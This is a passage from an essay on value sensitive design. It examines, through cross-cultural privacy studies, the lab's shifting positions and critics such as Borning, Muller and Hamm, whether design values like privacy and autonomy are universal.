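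The answers depended heavily on how the researchers put the question. Only 24% objected to a screen in an office that already had a window, but 47% objected to one in an apartment half a mile away. The University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006) reports that 55% expressed some concern about the capture and display of their image. Even on a single campus, people agreed about a standard case of privacy but disagreed about a less familiar one. In the interviews, every passer-by considered a handwritten diary private, but only slightly more than half thought the same of a whispered conversation in an outdoor café.

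In 2005 two master's students in Stockholm, Lina Eidmar and Catherine Sallmander Prien, repeated the study under the supervision of Kristina Höök, a professor of human-computer interaction. They placed a camera beside a campus walkway, collected 350 questionnaires and carried out 30 interviews. Friedman, Höök and colleagues (2008), in *Personlig integritet*, found Swedes "substantially more concerned" than Americans about privacy in public places. Women were generally more concerned than men in both countries, but the gap was wider in the United States. KTH's *Storebror ser dig* (2006), a press release from the Stockholm technical university, gives some figures:

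| | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised by the camera | About half | 75% |
| Saw a violation of privacy | About a quarter | Nearly half |

The Washington announcement of the Swedish results mentions "a similar pattern" in Stockholm, while the Swedish announcement emphasises how much more the Swedes objected. Both descriptions are fair. In each country some people objected, women more than men, and people were more willing to accept a screen on campus than one elsewhere, but the proportions differed greatly between the countries. The two descriptions illustrate the lab's rule about abstraction.

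The comparison gives the universal claim only limited support. The results fit the claim, since people in both countries cared about privacy but differed over how far it extends. But if hardly any Swedes had minded the camera, the lab could still have replied that they valued privacy in other settings. The comparison is also a weak test because it covered only two university campuses, both in rich Western countries.

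It is also unclear why the Swedes objected more. Höök had expected little difference. After reading the interviews, she suggested that Swedes trust the authorities and expect the law to protect their private lives, whereas Americans do not. Friedman had suggested that people in Seattle may have accepted a screen on campus because they trusted the university and saw it as benevolent. Trust could lead people either to object or to accept, but neither study tested either explanation.

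Translation adds a further difficulty. Björklund (2013) notes in *Hur kan kameraövervakning på allmän plats vara ett hot mot den personliga integriteten?*, an article on video surveillance, that the Swedish word for privacy is *integritet*. The word is close to the English "integrity", and a violation of one's integrity may sound graver than a violation of one's privacy. Its use in politics has also shifted. In *From privacy to protection*, Hansen Löfstrand follows two decades of Swedish policy on police cameras and finds that politicians came to present surveillance as a way to safeguard personal integrity. People who agree that *integritet* matters can therefore disagree about whether a camera threatens or protects it.

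Attitudes to a camera also depend on its purpose. When Lusax (2018), a Swedish research group on security, polled 1,000 Swedes by telephone, 90% were positive about surveillance cameras in public spaces. The campus camera had no security purpose and only gave an office worker a view. A designer who concluded from the earlier study that Swedes dislike cameras in general would misjudge most of the public.

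### Long-distance relationships in an Arab setting

Research on cultures whose traditions are less like those in which the lab developed its ideas is a harder test of universality. Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley (2011), in *(Whose) value-sensitive design*, studied how 11 Arab people used technology to keep up long-distance romantic relationships. They found similarities to earlier research on intimacy in the West, and differences that they traced to what Arab culture expects of men and women. Participants used the technology to act out conventional roles. Alsheikh and colleagues relate these practices to Islamic values of support and the protection of women, and use Islamic feminist theory to interpret them.

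A defender of the universal claim can easily accommodate this, since couples in both settings want closeness, and protection could count as a form of human welfare. But knowing that welfare and autonomy are universal would not tell a designer which interpretation of a particular feature is right. Suppose an app tells a man when his fiancée has arrived home. A designer guided by the lab's definition of autonomy might see a tool for control and leave the feature out. The couple might see it as ordinary care, or they might disagree, with him seeing care and her seeing control.

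*Understanding online communication through Arab eyes*, an earlier workshop paper by Lindley, Rode and Alsheikh (2010) on the same research, argues that Western values are designed into communication technology, while Arab values influence how people use and adapt it. It warns against treating mainstream cultural values as universal in a general theory. The lab runs this risk with its abstract definitions. If American researchers define privacy or autonomy and then look for it abroad, they will notice the parts of other people's values that match and may treat the rest as incidental local detail.

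Eleven people are too few to represent Arab culture, and the study compared them with published findings rather than with Western couples who answered the same questions. Some Western couples also expect men to protect women, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears. The study is better evidence of what designers can overlook than of which values a culture lacks.

Abokhodair and Vieweg (2016) studied how citizens of the Arab Gulf states understand and practise privacy when they use technology, and how Islam and cultural tradition shape the norms around it. Their participants have a concept that the researchers can recognise as privacy, which supports the lab's claim that some values are universal. But where religious duty helps to decide what should stay private, privacy may be partly an obligation to others. The lab defines it only as a claim that an individual holds, and a person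 can waive a claim more easily than a duty. A photo-sharing service that asks only the person who posts a picture for consent would satisfy someone who sees privacy as an individual claim, but could still offend someone who sees it as a duty to others.

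## How the lab changed its position on universal values

Alan Borning co-wrote the 2006 paper that made universal values a feature of VSD. He later criticised that position with Michael Muller, a specialist in participatory design, in *Next steps for value sensitive design* (Borning and Muller, 2012). They still regarded VSD as a principled approach to values, but thought it "overclaims in a number of key respects" and that this put people off using it. The VSD Lab includes the paper in *Publications*, the list of its own work.

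### Four proposals from 2012

Borning and Muller wanted VSD to moderate its position on universal values. They also wanted the lab to tell designers who drew up lists of values, in this case a group of Western, upper-middle-class academics. They proposed that researchers quote participants directly, because a researcher who paraphrases them may report her own opinions as theirs. They also proposed that researchers describe their own backgrounds and values instead of writing as an anonymous "we".

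The proposals support one another. If readers do not know who chose the values or who interpreted the interviews, they cannot tell whether a value is widely shared or just familiar to the researchers.

The argument about universal values is mainly historical. People who believe in such values have sometimes concluded that their own group, culture or religion is the keeper of them and should impose them on others, occasionally with tragic results. Basing the claim on evidence does not remove the danger, since people have often given supposedly scientific reasons for abusing the less privileged. This history does not show that the claim is false, because a value could be universal even if conquerors had used it as an excuse, but it does give the developers of a design method a reason to be careful about what they assert on behalf of everyone who uses it.

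Borning and Muller therefore proposed a pluralist position. VSD would include no claim about whether values are universal or relative to a culture. Researchers would take their own position in each project and defend it.

The pluralist proposal differs from relativism, which denies that anyone can judge a culture's values from outside. If a ministry commissions an app that lets men approve or refuse their wives' trips abroad, the proposal still allows a designer who thinks freedom of movement is a universal right to condemn the app, refuse the work and explain why. But she cannot say that VSD commits every designer to her view of universal values.

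The claim that VSD put people off by overclaiming is harder to assess. Aditya Johri and Sumitra Nair used VSD in an Indian e-government project in 2011 while rejecting its position on universal values, so the position did not deter everyone. In a section of the lab's 2019 book, Lisa Nathan cites a small 2010 survey that suggested VSD had little influence outside universities. She connects this with the short deadlines and limited resources of commercial design, which would be obstacles whatever VSD's position on culture.

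### The review by Davis and Nathan

Lisa Nathan and Janet Davis, who were among the first to take doctorates under VSD's founders, later reviewed the approach and its critics, stating that they did not speak for the lab. They described universal values as a frequent target of criticism, but credited the lab with having allowed for cultural differences. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn had argued strongly that human welfare and ownership of property were universal, while accepting that cultures differ over other values, such as cooperation and competition. Where values differ, a system may suit only one culture unless its designers make it adaptable.

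Davis and Nathan contrasted this with a 2008 paper by David Saab, who saw privacy and autonomy as values of individualist cultures and group cohesion as a value of collectivist ones. Saab acknowledged that this model needed more evidence. Davis and Nathan concluded that a universal claim remains contentious even when it is based on data, because new data can overturn it.

They then reduced the eight features in the 2006 paper to four core commitments:

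- Designers consider values from the start of a project and throughout it.
- Technology and the people who use it shape each other.
- Designers consider both direct and indirect stakeholders.
- Projects combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

The lab left out the universality claim because researchers disputed it. The dispute is a reason to keep the claim out of a statement of common ground, but it does not settle whether the claim is true. The lab's shorter version does show that the method does not need the claim, because a team can identify the people an app affects, interview them and change the software without assuming that every culture shares a particular value.

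### What the lab adopted in 2019

The nine core commitments that open the theory chapter of Friedman and Hendry's book do not include the universality claim. They don't present this as a change. When they assess how well VSD has lasted, they write that its core commitments "have remained largely intact". This is generous, given that the 2006 paper had listed universality among the features that together set VSD apart.

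They respond to the criticism by saying that their definition of a value strikes a suitable balance between two opposite complaints. Philosophers complain that it is too vague, while people who favour culture-specific positions complain that it may imply too much universality. Researchers may work from the perspective of a particular culture or community, but they then have to bring out the ethical side of that perspective.

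Friedman and Hendry return to the question in the book's conclusion and call it "a most challenging one". They write that VSD gives no definitive answer on whether universal values exist, how people should define them, what gives them standing or whether they do more good than harm. This is close to what Borning and Muller had proposed. But Friedman and Hendry depart from a fully pluralist position by adding that VSD theory nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice, which they describe as "values of a universal nature".

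They attribute the nudge to four commitments:

- to define values broadly, as whatever matters to people, but with a focus on ethics
- to consider direct and indirect stakeholders and treat both as legitimate
- to represent and address tensions between values by appropriate means
- to consider how a technology and its social setting develop together

Friedman and Hendry describe an idealised project in which the team identifies the people affected and the values at stake, then finds that some of the values conflict. The team has to decide whose interests matter more or reconcile them, and this pushes it to state its ethical reasons.

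For the travel app, husbands and border officials would be direct stakeholders. A wife might never open the app, but she could not leave the country without her husband's approval, so the team would have to consider her too. The team would probably find that the app could stop her from taking a job abroad or escaping a violent marriage. A team that studied only the app's users could easily miss this.

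### Whether the four commitments do what the lab says

The method's universalism comes mostly from its commitment to stakeholders. Friedman and Hendry write that this commitment "extends human dignity and moral standing to those affected by a technology". It is a universal moral rule in the form of a procedure, because it applies to a wife even if local custom gives her no say.

The other three commitments give the team less guidance. A focus on ethics would make the team discuss the husband's authority in moral terms, but people who defend that authority also consider it moral. The commitment to "appropriate means" doesn't specify which means are appropriate. Thinking about the social setting might lead the team to recommend changing the law, but it might equally help the ministry enforce the existing law more effectively.

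Even the commitment to stakeholders does not settle how much the wife's interests should count. Friedman and Hendry also allow designers to set some groups aside if they give a rationale, but provide no general test of whether a rationale is good enough. The ministry could argue that husbands already speak for their wives. A conscientious team would reject this, but it would need a moral argument from outside the four commitments.

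The lab no longer bases VSD on the empirical claim that all cultures share certain values. It still expects designers to treat everyone significantly affected as having moral standing, whatever a particular culture believes, but this expectation is now part of the method.

The empirical claim also remains in the book. In the introduction, Friedman and Hendry write that "all human beings have enduring desires", including the desires to survive, live in health, belong to a community, experience beauty and prepare for death. They also say that every human being is entitled to clean water. These statements are at least as sweeping as the 2006 claim about "certain values", but the book does not list them among VSD's core commitments.

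The phrase "values of a universal nature" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every culture recognises dignity, that dignity matters whether or not a culture recognises it, or only that dignity concerns human beings in general. The wife's case against the app depends on the second meaning. If the phrase has only the first or third meaning, designers still need to explain what entitles them to override a local custom.

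### A method developed mostly in the West

Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that most VSD work has been done in the United States and Europe. They suggest that projects elsewhere would help reveal any Western worldview in the approach, "should such exist". For example, they ask how VSD's even-handed and largely individualistic treatment of stakeholders would work in a hierarchical or communal society.

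The difficulty could arise before anyone mentions a value, because the choice of whom to interview is not culturally neutral. A team that interviews each member of a household separately assumes that each has their own interests and may state them freely. If the eldest member normally speaks for everyone, the others may find the interview improper or repeat what they think the elder would say. But if the team speaks only to the elder, it may never hear that a daughter-in-law disagrees.

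The VSD Lab has some experience outside the West. It lists publications from 2009 onwards on preserving and sharing material connected with the international criminal tribunal for Rwanda, some written with Rwandan colleagues. Friedman and Hendry also name several exceptions to the Western pattern and call for new theory and methods for other cultures, but they still judge the framework robust in its coverage. That judgement is premature for culture, because they leave open whether the framework's treatment of stakeholders would suit the societies they mention.

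### From the grand challenges to the second edition

A year after the book, the lab's leaders reported in *The future of value sensitive design* (Friedman, Hendry and colleagues, 2020) that VSD had achieved "many" of the four proposals made in 2012. Their only example is that researchers now commonly include a section about their own background and values. This fulfils the proposal about the researcher's voice, but it does not show that VSD has achieved the first proposal, which they describe as "adopting a pluralistic position on values".

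Others in the field still considered the question open. In November 2016, 41 researchers met in Leiden to plan the next decade of VSD, and in 2021 the organisers, who included Friedman and Hendry, published eight "grand challenges" from the meeting. In the challenge on values, they quote the 2006 claim as a prominent statement of VSD's position. They then ask whether every culture must adopt a value for it to be meaningful, whether a value matters more when more people hold it, and who would have the authority to write a definitive list.

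After a study of older people in Australia, Oliver Burmeister and colleagues proposed in 2011 that VSD should add freedom as a core value. Interviews in one country cannot show that freedom belongs on a universal list, though it may well deserve a place there. The 2021 paper treats both universal and culture-specific values as problematic and calls for more work on the apparent paradox. Participants had also considered cultural sensitivity as a separate topic, but it did not become one of the eight challenges.

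In 2021 the organisers were content to publish the question as unresolved. But the participants had drafted the challenges before the 2019 book came out, so the paper does not show that the lab returned to its 2006 position.

The VSD Lab says that 40% of the material in the book's 2026 second edition is new, including five methods, three areas of application and some "new theory", which it does not describe. In one of the added methods, Diverse Voices, people from underrepresented groups comment on draft technology policies, which is consistent with the 2012 proposal about participants. Neither the lab's announcement nor Penguin Random House's mentions a change to the definition of a value, the list of thirteen or the position on universality.

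Friedman and Hendry's recent remarks are consistent with the 2019 position. The Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) quotes Hendry as saying that VSD begins with a commitment to good work and "human flourishing". He also encourages organisations and design teams to write their own working definitions, so the aim is general but each team decides what its values mean in practice. Friedman says that engineers often feel paralysed because they are not moral philosophers, and that the lab responded with tools for making "progress, not perfection". That is sensible advice for an engineer with a deadline, but a team still needs some idea of what would count as progress for the wife in the travel app example.

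### The case against a single ethics of technology

Some critics think leaving the question open does not go far enough. In *Designing for Whom?*, Hamm (2025) objects to the assumption that people everywhere share one reality and differ only in what they value within it. The essay appeared on the website of 4TU.Ethics and Technology, a Dutch research centre that has funded doctoral projects using VSD. Hamm draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western ethics treated one kind of person (rational, white, male, propertied and secular) as the human being in general.

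Hamm names VSD among the methods that try to include marginalised communities but often make them describe their worlds "in terms intelligible to the dominant one". Suppose a community regards a river as an ancestor. A VSD team might record this under environmental sustainability, which the lab defines by an ecosystem's ability to meet needs. The team would have included the community's concern, but it would have described the river as a resource rather than an ancestor. Borning and Muller's proposals would make the team's background visible but would not necessarily prevent this.

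VSD can accommodate such a case better than the criticism suggests. Friedman and Hendry accept that sacred mountaintops can be stakeholders and that a team may decide to build nothing, which Hamm also recommends in some cases. But "stakeholder" is a designers' term, and a community may not think of an ancestor as one party among several whose interests a team can balance. The essay does not examine a particular VSD project, so it identifies a risk without showing how often it occurs.

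### Criticising a harmful local norm

The opposite worry is that designers who give up universal values cannot criticise a harmful custom. If the designer of the travel app can appeal only to her own culture, the ministry can reply that its culture is different. The case against a single ethics faces the same problem, because its principle that no community should define another's world is meant to apply to every community. Hamm's condemnation of colonialism, for example, does not seem to depend on whether the colonisers' culture disapproved of it.

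Hamm might answer that this is a political choice, since the essay urges designers to "choose a side". But the ministry has also chosen a side, so the designer needs a reason why hers is better, and that reason has to apply to people who do not already agree with her.

A researcher can often find grounds for criticizing a technology within the local culture. Some wives may already object to their husbands' control, and a religious duty to protect one's wife could count against an app that traps her with a violent man. Such criticism is more likely to persuade people than a foreigner's list of values, and it fits the lab's request that researchers bring out the ethics within a culture's own perspective.

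It works less well when local morality denies that the victims count at all. In a slaveholding society, a designer could find enslaved people who objected to a system for tracking runaways, but the slaveholders would say that those objections carried no weight. To reject that answer, she has to hold that everyone affected has moral standing, whatever the society believes. She can hold this without showing that all thirteen values on the lab's list are universal, or that every culture understands privacy in the same way. Borning and Muller's proposal lets her take this position as her own. The 2019 book goes a little further, because its commitment to stakeholders lets her argue that a team that ignored the enslaved people had not followed the method properly.
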